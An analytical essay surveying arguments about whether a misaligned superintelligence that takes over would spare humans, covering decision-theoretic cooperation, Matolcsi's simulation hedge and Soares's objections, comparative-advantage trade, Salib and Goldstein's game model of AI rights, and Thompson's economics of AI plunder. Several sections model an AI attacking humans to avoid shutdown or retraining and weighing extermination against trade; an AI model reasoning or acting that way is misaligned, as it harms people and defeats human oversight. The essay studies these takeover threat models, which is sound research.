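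This kind of cooperation does not require the beneficiary to give anything back. In one of Oesterheld's examples, people stand in a long line without knowing their places. Each can either give $5 to the next person down or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person above, so Tit for Tat doesn't help. But a person who decides to give can expect that whoever is above her, reasoning in the same way, is giving too. Giving is worthwhile if her decision should raise her confidence of receiving the $5 by more than 40 percentage points. An AI that had overpowered humanity might think of itself as one place above humans and an unknown number of places below somebody else.

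If everyone knows their place, cooperation can unravel from the top, because the first person has nobody above her and takes the $2. The same thing can happen from the end of a repeated game when the players know which round is last. Agents can avoid this if they stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning their places. An AI that didn't do so would have less reason to help anyone below it as it became more certain that nothing stood above it. Oesterheld also held that only helping other superrational cooperators brings this benefit. Humans who don't reason superrationally would gain only if agents who do happened to care about them.

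Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the idea into a bargaining model. In one example, two kinds of agent can each spend resources on the other's goals, with diminishing returns. The gains from trade shrink as each becomes less confident that the other kind exists. If returns follow a square root, halving an already low confidence cuts the gains to about a quarter. If returns are logarithmic, the gains fall more slowly. Treutlein also showed that under a standard formula for dividing the gains, some members can occasionally do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. So Alexander overstated his case when he said that joining the pact is always better than staying out.

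### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) relied less on any particular bargain. He used "cosmic host" to mean any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thought such a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in so many ways. He also thought its members may have developed shared norms by interacting or by predicting one another's choices.

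An AI would have a prudential reason to follow these norms if the host could affect anything the AI cared about. Bostrom thought there could be moral reasons too. A passenger sharing a sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom concluded that humans should try to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates and respects the host's norms.

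A good cosmic citizen might not be good to humans. The host might approve of human values because they are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so they would leave plenty for others. But Bostrom also considered a host made up mostly of AIs whose creators had failed to align them. If such failures tend to produce the same goal, those AIs might prefer that humans fail to align their AIs too. His argument is a reasonable case for humility about what stronger minds want, but it is a weak guarantee of human survival because we don't know what they want.

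### The simulation hedge

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tried to settle what at least some of the stronger minds would want. He proposed that if humans ever build an aligned superintelligence and spread through space, they should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the operators give it ten planets in the real universe if it leaves the humans alive and free and alters itself so that it will never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it fails to meet these conditions, the operators stop it and perhaps leave it a server to run on.

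An AI that took over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated.

The idea is older than this proposal, and Matolcsi traced it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addressed the AI directly and gave it several reasons not to exterminate humanity. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* describes a variant that needs no simulations, in which humans would broadcast a message asking aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

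Let c be what sparing humans costs the AI and r the reward for passing a test, both as shares of the universe's resources. Let p be the probability that somebody is testing the AI and will pay the reward. If the AI cares only about the total resources it can expect to control, sparing humans pays when

p × r > (1 − p) × c.

This is equivalent to p > c/(c + r). If the AI gives up one planet (c = 1) for a possible reward of ten (r = 10), p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. If p is 1%, the reward has to exceed 99 planets, and if p is one in a million, the reward has to be about a million planets.

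An AI might lose very little by sparing humans. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. It might lose more through delay, since the quickest way to start colonising space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even allowing for rival aliens. He thought people would happily give up a ten-millionth to survive, so the reward would still be ten times the loss and the threshold would stay at 9%.

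So the size of c matters less than its ratio to r, at least until the reward becomes more than anyone could provide. The AI's goals matter too. An AI that wanted only to survive would lose almost nothing by giving up a planet and would care a great deal about not being shut down, so Matolcsi thought humans could strike a much better bargain with it.

### More simulations or larger rewards

Humans could seemingly make p as high as they liked by running more simulations. Suppose a fraction w of civilisations like ours keep control of their AI, and each of them runs N simulations of a takeover. The other civilisations each suffer one real takeover. A newly dominant AI that can't tell whether its takeover is real or simulated should then set p at wN/(wN + 1 − w). If one civilisation in ten keeps control and runs nine simulations, p is 50%.

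Putting this value of p into the earlier condition gives

w × N × r > (1 − w) × c.

Each successful civilisation gives out a total reward of N × r, so a million rewards of one planet have the same effect as a hundred thousand rewards of ten planets. Running more simulations makes it more likely that an AI is being tested, but this helps only if the total reward also rises.

Nate Soares made a similar point in the discussion below Matolcsi's post, saying that the argument doesn't depend on the number of simulations. Matolcsi agreed for an AI that maximises expected resources, but thought actual simulations might still sway an AI that reasoned differently. He also acknowledged that, despite his title, the proposal involves no trick. People in worlds where alignment succeeds would be using some of their resources to save people in worlds where it fails.

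### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was responding to a post by Soares, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares argued that a sophisticated decision theory does not make an AI friendly. Such an AI cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and humans usually have nothing to offer. For example, if humans asked for half the universe and promised to give the AI some of that half in return, the AI would get more by keeping everything.

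Matolcsi's version avoids this problem, since he asks for one planet and offers several in return, all from worlds where humans won. Soares also expected an AI to ignore threats, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi replied that he was making an offer, not a threat, and that an AI that refused it would not be harmed. He agreed that people today could not build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, but thought their descendants, with the resources of whole galaxies, could fool an AI that was only just able to take over the world.

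Soares's more serious objection concerns w, the fraction of worlds like ours that succeed. If someone gives humanity a 20% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard alignment is, it doesn't follow that a fifth of those worlds will succeed. If the problem is too hard for people like us, nearly all of them will fail. Soares considered a case in which success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. Each successful civilisation would then have to give up nearly 40 billion trillion times the resources needed to spare Earth. He thought the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the others, even if they gave up everything they had.

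Matolcsi replied that the relevant worlds could have diverged from ours two hundred years ago rather than at the last minute, and that some might have been much more careful. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt added that aliens might also offer resources in exchange for sparing humans. He guessed that evolved species and their allies control around half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of the total would be enough to prevent extermination. Soares answered that distant civilisations would have an enormous number of other failed species to rescue.

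That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the burden on each rescuer depends on how many failures there are for every success, not on their total number. If half of all civilisations succeed, each successful one has to rescue only one other. Soares's objection is strong if success is extremely rare everywhere, or if distant civilisations don't care about strangers, but nobody knows whether either is true.

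The survivors might also decide not to hand over the resources. Matolcsi promised to put his own resources into the scheme if he lived to see such a future. Another commenter, Wei Dai, compared this promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult would probably keep the vow if the child had asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Dai replied that even this fraction would matter more to people in the far future if they could put every extra planet to good use.

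### If the unseen minds want something else

An AI that suspects someone is testing it still has to guess what the test is for. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might reward an AI for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for something no human has thought of.

Let q be the probability that somebody will pay the AI a reward s for not sparing humans. Sparing them then pays only when

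p × r > (1 − p − q) × c + q × s.

Suppose each reward is ten planets, sparing humans means giving up one planet, and p is 20%. Sparing humans is clearly worthwhile if there are no rival testers, but not once q rises above about 13%. If the AI has no idea which behaviour an unseen mind would reward, the two possible rewards cancel out, leaving only the loss of the planet.

Matolcsi thought that the AI would have some idea of who might be simulating it. Descendants of humans are among the beings most likely to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and those who care about humans have an especially good reason to do so. He hoped that a future AI would read his post and treat it as evidence that people like him exist. This is a fair reply to the claim that the AI would know nothing about its possible simulators, though he conceded that the AI might think of so many that it ignored them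 all.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to go ahead. If alignment rarely succeeded, such AIs would have far more resources for this than humans. Matolcsi answered that they would also have to offer more than humans, who would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that valued every planet equally would have no reason to match that offer. The reply doesn't cover an AI that mainly wants to survive, which might promise long life to all its simulated copies, and Matolcsi admitted that he did not know how to reason about that case.

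Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p or q. An AI can't count past tests, and under Matolcsi's rules it forfeits the reward if it investigates before committing. The hedge is most persuasive when c is tiny, because even a rough guess may then be enough. It would help least during the takeover itself, when killing many people might greatly improve the AI's chance of winning. Matolcsi did not expect the prospect of losing a few planets to prevent those killings.

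### Prudence that may turn into something else

An AI that spares humans to win ten planets is acting prudently. It doesn't value their lives, and until it commits itself to sparing them, it would have no reason to let them live if it became certain that nobody was testing it. If it made that commitment by altering itself, it would leave them alone even after ruling out a test, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps an agreement when it would gain more by cheating. That would make humans safer, but the AI would be following a rule against harming them without caring about them.

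Alexander's pact could produce something closer to altruism. Its members replace their goals with a mixture that includes other agents' goals, so they would then pursue some of those goals as ends in themselves, though their reason for joining would still have been selfish. Bostrom's moral reasons are different, and he noted that an AI might follow them only if it already had moral motives.

The goals developers train into an AI would still matter even if every AI joined such a compromise. Oesterheld argued that each AI's original goals help determine what the compromise contains, so a civilisation that built a paperclip maximiser would give paperclips more weight in it.

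Matolcsi's hedge also requires altruism from humans. The people who give up planets for it have already survived, and those they rescue can never repay them. He admitted that someone who wanted only to maximize happiness in the universe should reject it, because it gives up several planets to save one. He supported it because he did not want his friends and their children to die.

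## The view that even an uncaring AI would gain from trade with humans

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century that you can gain from trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. If that holds for AIs, even one that cared nothing about humans could have a reason to keep them alive and working. An AI that spared humans in case someone more powerful was watching would have to guess who that might be, whereas an AI that spared them for trade could observe its trading partners. But people also use land and energy, which the AI might rather have for itself.

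### Comparative advantage

Someone has an absolute advantage in making a thing if they use fewer resources to make it than others do. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less of other things to make it than others do. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

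The AI is 2,000 times better at making hamburgers and 500 times better at making videos. But the AI uses as much energy to make one video as to make four hamburgers, while the person uses only as much as for one hamburger. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in videos, and both sides gain from trading at any price between one and four hamburgers per video.

Suppose the person and the AI agree to trade one video for two hamburgers. The person makes the video for 10,000 joules and gets two hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make. The AI makes the hamburgers for 10 joules and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Each uses half the energy it would have needed without the trade. Both would still gain if the AI became better at both tasks, unless it ended up better than the person at both by exactly the same factor.

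### When force or replacement pays better

The AI saves only 10 joules on each video it buys, while the person uses 10,000 joules to make one. If the AI seized that energy, it could make 500 videos. If it would lose only the trade by failing, it should try to seize the energy whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. So comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who are already safe from it, but does little to protect people who aren't.

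Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a similar conclusion in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a more general model in which an agent's actions change different regions of a universe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, explained in *New paper* (2015) that agents trade only while they gain more from it than from taking resources by force or other means. A powerful agent also has an incentive to reshape the places where humans live, unless it values those places as they are.

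Rich countries usually trade with poor ones instead of conquering them, but an AI might not treat humans the same way. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and a conqueror needs time and effort to win over the people or rebuild the infrastructure. One country is also very rarely better than another at everything, let alone 500 times better.

A stronger party could also replace humans with better trading partners. The economic historian Gregory Clark gave the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924 as engines took over much of their work. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

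The hamburger example has the same problem. The AI would never trade more than four hamburgers, which take it 20 joules to make, for a video. The person uses 10,000 joules to make the video, so someone who had to compete with the AI to buy energy could not afford to work. Someone who already owned energy would do much better to sell it. The AI can turn 10,000 joules into 2,000 hamburgers, so it could offer 1,000 hamburgers for that energy and still gain 5,000 joules. That would make the owner rich, as long as the AI respected the owner's property and there was still energy to sell.

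### Humans and AIs under present law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the law could make an AI more likely to respect such bargains. They consider AIs that have somewhat different goals from humans, can anticipate what people will do, and would have some chance of winning a conflict.

Under present law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%, so the company would have a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals. If it resisted, courts, police and perhaps the army would support the company. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable everyone who might intervene. The company would benefit from a better replacement, while the rest of humanity would share the risk of retaliation.

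Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

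This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack, even though each would get three times as much from peace.

The numbers are only illustrative, but their order reflects several assumptions. A successful attacker gains whatever the loser would have used. Fighting destroys resources, especially when both sides attack, and attacking is better than having to defend. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

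Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit. If war destroyed so much that even a lone attacker got less than 3,000, it would be an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. If mutual attack were worse for each side than giving in, it would be a game of chicken, in which each side wants to attack only if the other holds back. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

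### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting or reprogramming AIs. A company could still make an AI work almost entirely for human goals, so Salib and Goldstein call the humans' aggressive option "exploit" and the AI's peaceful option "obey". They suppose that this protection shifts 1,500 in payoff from humans to the AI whenever humans exploit an AI that obeys. If humans exploit it, the AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. If the AI obeys, humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so it is an equilibrium for humans to exploit and the AI to obey.

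This works only for some payoffs. Let X be the lone attacker's payoff and t the amount the right transfers to the AI. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it only if X − t is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if X is above 4,000. When X is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. When X is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer meets both conditions.

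Even where the right works, humans are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by not attacking.

The AI might also doubt that the right would last. Everything it gains from the right is a loss to humans, who would be tempted to revoke it. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack before that happened. An AI that foresaw this would treat the right as worthless.

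### How contracts could make peace pay

Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack. In Filan's *44* (2025), a podcast interview about the proposal, Salib asked, "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" He and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, because the courts would still exist to enforce them if either side cheated.

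Without courts, an ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer can take the goods without paying and a seller can take the money without delivering. Each might get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. A court can make the lone cheater pay damages, which leaves each party with 2 after legal costs. Each then does better by keeping the bargain whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other keeps it and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats.

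A successful attack gains 5,000, far more than the 3 each side gains from a trade, but it can happen only once. If trade continues, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to keep trading, provided that, as in other repeated games, neither side knows which trade will be the last.

Discounting can make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein leave it out, saying that in general it would only increase the number needed. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, this condition is fairly easy to meet, because they need to value a payoff a year away at only about 80% of its present worth. If they trade once a year, that figure rises to 99.94%. The argument therefore depends on trade being frequent, or on each trade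 being large compared with what an attacker could seize.

The right to make contracts also depends on other rights. An AI that couldn't own property would gain nothing from a bargain, since its owner could take the proceeds. If people could destroy it at will, their offers would amount to threats, so it would also need the right to sue them for harming it. Corporations already have all three rights. Filan suggested that reputation might serve much of the same purpose, as it does between people and the shops they use. Salib agreed that it helps, but thought that reputation alone works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly.

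Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have, because they think that rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities would make humans less safe. They point out that an AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so the law could fine it for breaking rules, including a rule against making itself more capable without human oversight.

These rights would not guarantee peace. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. For peace to hold, each side has to believe the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, to AIs too weak to demand them. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which should make their intentions more believable.

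Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings support the idea that trade reduces violence, but they concern groups with similar abilities, neither of which could easily do the other's work at a fraction of the cost.

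### Which AIs the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs. People can control a weak AI without giving it rights. An extremely powerful one might defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and have no use for human work. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, humans will die whether or not they grant those rights.

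They think that the middle range is wide, because an AI could surpass humans at everything and still benefit from their work. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. While its chips are steering a robot around a server room, they aren't finding primes. If the AI is short of chips, it would do better to pay people to maintain the servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it would rather do the work itself, because it uses less energy than they do. It would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

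The hamburger example turns out so badly for the person partly because it measures everything in energy, which both sides need. If chips were the scarce resource, killing the person would free up little that the AI wanted. But people also use land, water and raw materials, which an AI might come to want if it wanted to build many more chip factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might relieve its energy shortage, for example by developing fusion reactors. It seems equally possible that the AI would start new projects and run short of energy again.

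Rights could also help an AI become too strong to need trade. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs that could own property would soon own all of it. The reply was that the answer depends largely on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. An AI might also acquire most human property legally, by persuading people to accept bad bargains.

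Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its earnings to grow until it could win a war easily, and then attack. They still think the rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. At worst, the rights would delay the war and leave humans less likely to win it. This defence depends heavily on their choice of game. In an assurance game, humans and AIs might have stayed at peace without the rights, and granting the rights could create a new danger.

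### What a superintelligence might take

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson extends the argument to AIs that no court could control. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. In this scenario, he gradually removes people's means of defense to see when the AI would still stop short of taking everything.

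In the first case, a government can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI would prefer stealing zinc to buying it, and buying it to being punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment. The threat is believable only if punishing the AI would harm people less than tolerating the theft, so they might leave many small thefts unpunished.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can avoid this by taking only some of the zinc, so that people are better off staying than leaving. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

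He then considers an AI with no rivals. People have nowhere else to go, but they will produce less if the AI takes everything they make. A patient AI therefore taxes them but leaves them enough to make working worthwhile. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who can have a stake in their subjects' prosperity because they live off it.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc and no long-term interest in the people who make it. They can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which is too little to be worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay them in advance to make it. It will do so if the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere.

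| Humans' position | Better outcome for humans | Worse outcome for humans |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | The AI pays the market price | Punishment costs too much, and the AI steals |
| They can flee to a rival AI | The AI takes part of their output | The AI takes everything once, and those who flee lose less to the rival |
| One AI rules them all | The AI taxes them indefinitely | The AI takes everything, and goes on taking whatever they make |
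| The AI has one chance to take from them | The AI pays them in advance | The AI ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

Thompson says people do worse in each successive case. His own payoffs don't entirely support this, since people whom the AI pays in advance do as well as in ordinary trade and better than people it taxes. The last case also leaves out the important possibility that the AI could force people to work. In that case the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but a superintelligence strong enough to take anything it liked could presumably also threaten people who produced too little.

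Thompson considers slavery only under an AI with a long-term interest in its subjects. He argues that such an AI would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. But these incentives would not protect people from cruelty that raised output, or give the AI a reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work.

### How patient the AI has to be

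Thompson's condition for taxing instead of plundering is easy to derive. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each year from a tax, and s what it gets each year after plundering. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S at once and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ) in total. Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

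δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose that plunder brings in 100 once, the tax brings in 30 a year, and people who have lost everything yield only 5 a year. Taxing is then at least as good for the AI as plundering if the discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and plundering 120, so the AI taxes. At 0.6, taxing is worth 75 and plundering 107.5, so it plunders. The same formula applies when people can flee, with s as what the AI still gets after they have moved.

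Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition, because an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't guarantee patience. An AI that expected a rival or a newer model to displace it within a year might take what it could before then. Thompson also warns, reasonably, that developers who try to make AIs safe by giving them short-term goals might make powerful ones more inclined to plunder.

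### What human work has to be worth

The AI's choice also depends heavily on the value of human output. If s is at least as large as T, the AI plunders at any discount factor below 1, however patient it is. Thompson assumes that s is small because people who have lost everything stop producing much, and in his model the AI depends on them for its later income. But an AI might put machines on the land and get more zinc from them than it ever got in tax. Machines replaced Britain's horses in the same way, and this is another form of the objection about better trading partners.

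Patience could then make matters worse for humans. Suppose machines that could replace people cost 200 to build and produce 40 a year from the following year. An AI that seized everything and built the machines would lose 100 in the first year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 260 and taxing is worth 300, so the AI leaves people in place. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth 660 and taxing 600, so the AI replaces them. On these figures, the AI leaves people in place only if its discount factor is between about 0.74 and 0.93.

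Thompson argues that human output would be valuable because of comparative advantage. He suggests that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, such as engineering for interstellar travel, and would leave the mining to people. That may be true while computing power is scarce and cheap machines can't do the work. It becomes less likely as AI gets better at designing such machines, since a simple mining robot need not take much of a superintelligence's attention.

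An AI that needed nothing from people would have no reason to tax them, but it might still harm them, for example by polluting the air they breathe. Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to cause less harm. But such an AI would have little use for their money or work, so it is hard to see what they could offer.

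## The view that altruism comes from evolution and training, not from reasoning

An AI that needed nothing from people might still look after them if it cared about them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about honour and kindness, how well it reasoned would have little to do with whether it cared. People care about each other because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and an AI would care about people only if the process that produced it had a similar effect. Biologists worked out decades ago how natural selection can produce such care, and they can say fairly exactly when it favours helping.

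### Helping without reasoning

In some bacteria that live in long chains, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen, as Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse each other's calves, and *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* explains this by simple rules, such as helping a mother who has helped before. Neither the cell nor the reindeer has to understand why its behaviour makes sense. A rule becomes more common if animals that follow it leave more descendants and pass it on to them.

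The puzzle is that costly helping seems to leave the helper with fewer descendants. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how it could spread anyway, because a helper's relatives may carry the same genes. Let c be what helping costs the helper and b what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring. Let r be their relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene taken from the helper is identical by descent to the recipient's. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

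r × b > c.

Suppose a bird can either raise two chicks of her own or help her sister raise five more than the sister could manage alone. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the five extra chicks count as 2.5, more than the two she gives up, and a gene that makes her help will spread. A cousin's relatedness is only 1/8, so five extra chicks for a cousin would count as about 0.6, and the bird should breed instead. If relatedness is zero, no number of extra chicks is enough to favor helping.

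Humans and AIs share no genes, so kin selection gives an AI no tendency to help people. Hendrycks points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and people would not want AIs to treat them as they treat cows. Copies of one AI are like identical twins, with a relatedness of 1. If AIs were competing to get themselves copied, selection would favour a copy that sacrificed itself whenever the other copies gained more than it lost. This suggests that evolution would make AIs loyal to each other before it made them loyal to us, though it doesn't mean that any two copies already care about each other.

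### Trivers and the returned favour

Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how natural selection could favour helping someone unrelated. In one of his examples, a drowning man has one chance in two of dying if nobody helps him, and a rescuer has one chance in twenty of dying in the attempt. A rescuer who never gets help in return gains nothing from taking that risk. But if two men each rescue the other once, each cuts his chance of dying from one in two to about one in ten. Trivers called this reciprocal altruism.

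Reciprocal altruism can fail if the person who was saved doesn't help in return. As in other repeated games, helping is worthwhile only if the two are likely enough to meet again. If the helper loses c and the recipient gains b each time, and w is the probability of another round, helping a Tit for Tat player is better than never helping when b/c is greater than 1/w. The gain has to be more than 1.25 times the loss if w is 0.8, and more than ten times the loss if w is 0.1.

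But reciprocity can't easily get started among defectors, because the first player to help loses c. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* describes direct reciprocity as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, also called an assurance game.

### Nowak's five rules

In "Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation" (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve, including kin selection and reciprocity. For each, he gave the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperators can survive competition from defectors.

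| Mechanism | b/c must be greater than | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: helping relatives | 1/r | 2 for full siblings |
| Direct reciprocity: helping those who help in return | 1/w, where w is the chance of another round | 1.25 if w is 0.8 |
| Indirect reciprocity: helping those with a good reputation | 1/q, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | 2 if q is 0.5 |
| Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster together | k, the average number of neighbours | 4 if each has four neighbours |
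| Group selection: cooperative groups outcompete others | 1 + n/m, where n is the largest group size and m the number of groups | 1.5 for 20 groups of up to 10 |

The threshold for direct reciprocity assumes that each side can do as much for the other. If an AI gives up 1 unit to help a person who can return at most 0.5, it loses no matter how often they meet. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity might work while AIs are about as capable as humans, but not once they are far ahead. He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them.

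Indirect reciprocity could protect people who have nothing to offer an AI, but only if someone whose opinion matters to the AI cares how it treats those people. AIs might judge each other entirely by how they treat other AIs, just as slaveholders could have excellent reputations for dealing honestly with each other.

Network reciprocity depends on individuals copying their more successful neighbours. An AI and a person can't simply copy each other, though a company might copy a rival whose cooperative AI was making more money. It is also unclear whether the theory describes people. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments seem to confirm the threshold, but that participants did not copy successful neighbours.

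Group selection could favour cooperation between humans and AIs if mixed groups did better than AI-only groups. That is plausible as long as humans contribute something, but Hendrycks expects AIs eventually to do better on their own. Group selection can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack members of others.

### Why another mind might lack sympathy

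These rules explain helpful behaviour, which is altruism in the biologist's sense. Caring about others can produce this behaviour. Trivers suggested that selection shaped several human emotions to manage the exchange of favours. Sympathy moves people to help those in greatest need, who gain the most and may be most grateful. Guilt leads someone who has cheated to make amends before the other person ends the relationship. These feelings are still sincere, since people who feel them aren't calculating the reproductive benefits.

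If sympathy and guilt come from evolution and training, a mind with a different history need not have either. It might understand guilt without feeling it, as someone who has never been seasick can understand seasickness. Better reasoning would not make it feel guilt, though it would help it predict what guilty people do.

The same argument removes a reason to fear AI. Natural selection gave people jealousy and a desire to dominate as well as sympathy. *Instrumental succession* (2026) warns against assuming that AIs will behave like living things, because evolution shaped animals' goals around reproduction, while engineers build AIs. On this view, an AI is as unlikely to hate us as to love us, though it might still harm us if we were in its way.

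The evolutionary account is good evidence that a mind could reason well and feel no sympathy. But, as Crisp's comparison with arithmetic suggests, it doesn't show that reasoning can't provide some other ground for concern for others. That stronger conclusion also requires Hume's claim that reason can't discover what to care about.

### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer accepted much of the evolutionary account but thought it left out the role of reasoning. Human altruism began with concern for relatives and members of one's own group. But people who live together and can talk have to justify themselves to each other. A hunter who takes the largest share of the meat has to give a reason the others could accept, such as having done most of the work, and not just that he likes meat. He must then accept the same reason when somebody else did most of the work.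 Once people are used to giving such reasons, they can ask why the reasons should apply only within the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who start can't be sure where it will take them.

This would explain why many people now give some weight to the interests of foreigners and animals who will never repay them. A defender of the evolutionary view could answer that this is sympathy misfiring. If selection gave people sympathy for a crying child when every child they met belonged to their own group, they may also feel it for a child on television. But misfiring sympathy doesn't easily explain why people sometimes change their minds after an argument, or help those for whom they feel very little. Singer seems right that reasoning helped widen people's concern, though trade and political pressure from excluded groups probably helped a good deal too.

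Singer's account is less reassuring about AI. The early humans he describes already cared about some others, and had to justify themselves to neighbours of roughly equal strength. An AI that cared about nobody would have no concern to widen, and a very powerful one would not need to justify itself to anyone. An AI that began with loyalty to its own copies might extend its concern to other AIs but not to humans, much as most people have extended theirs to other humans but not to cows.

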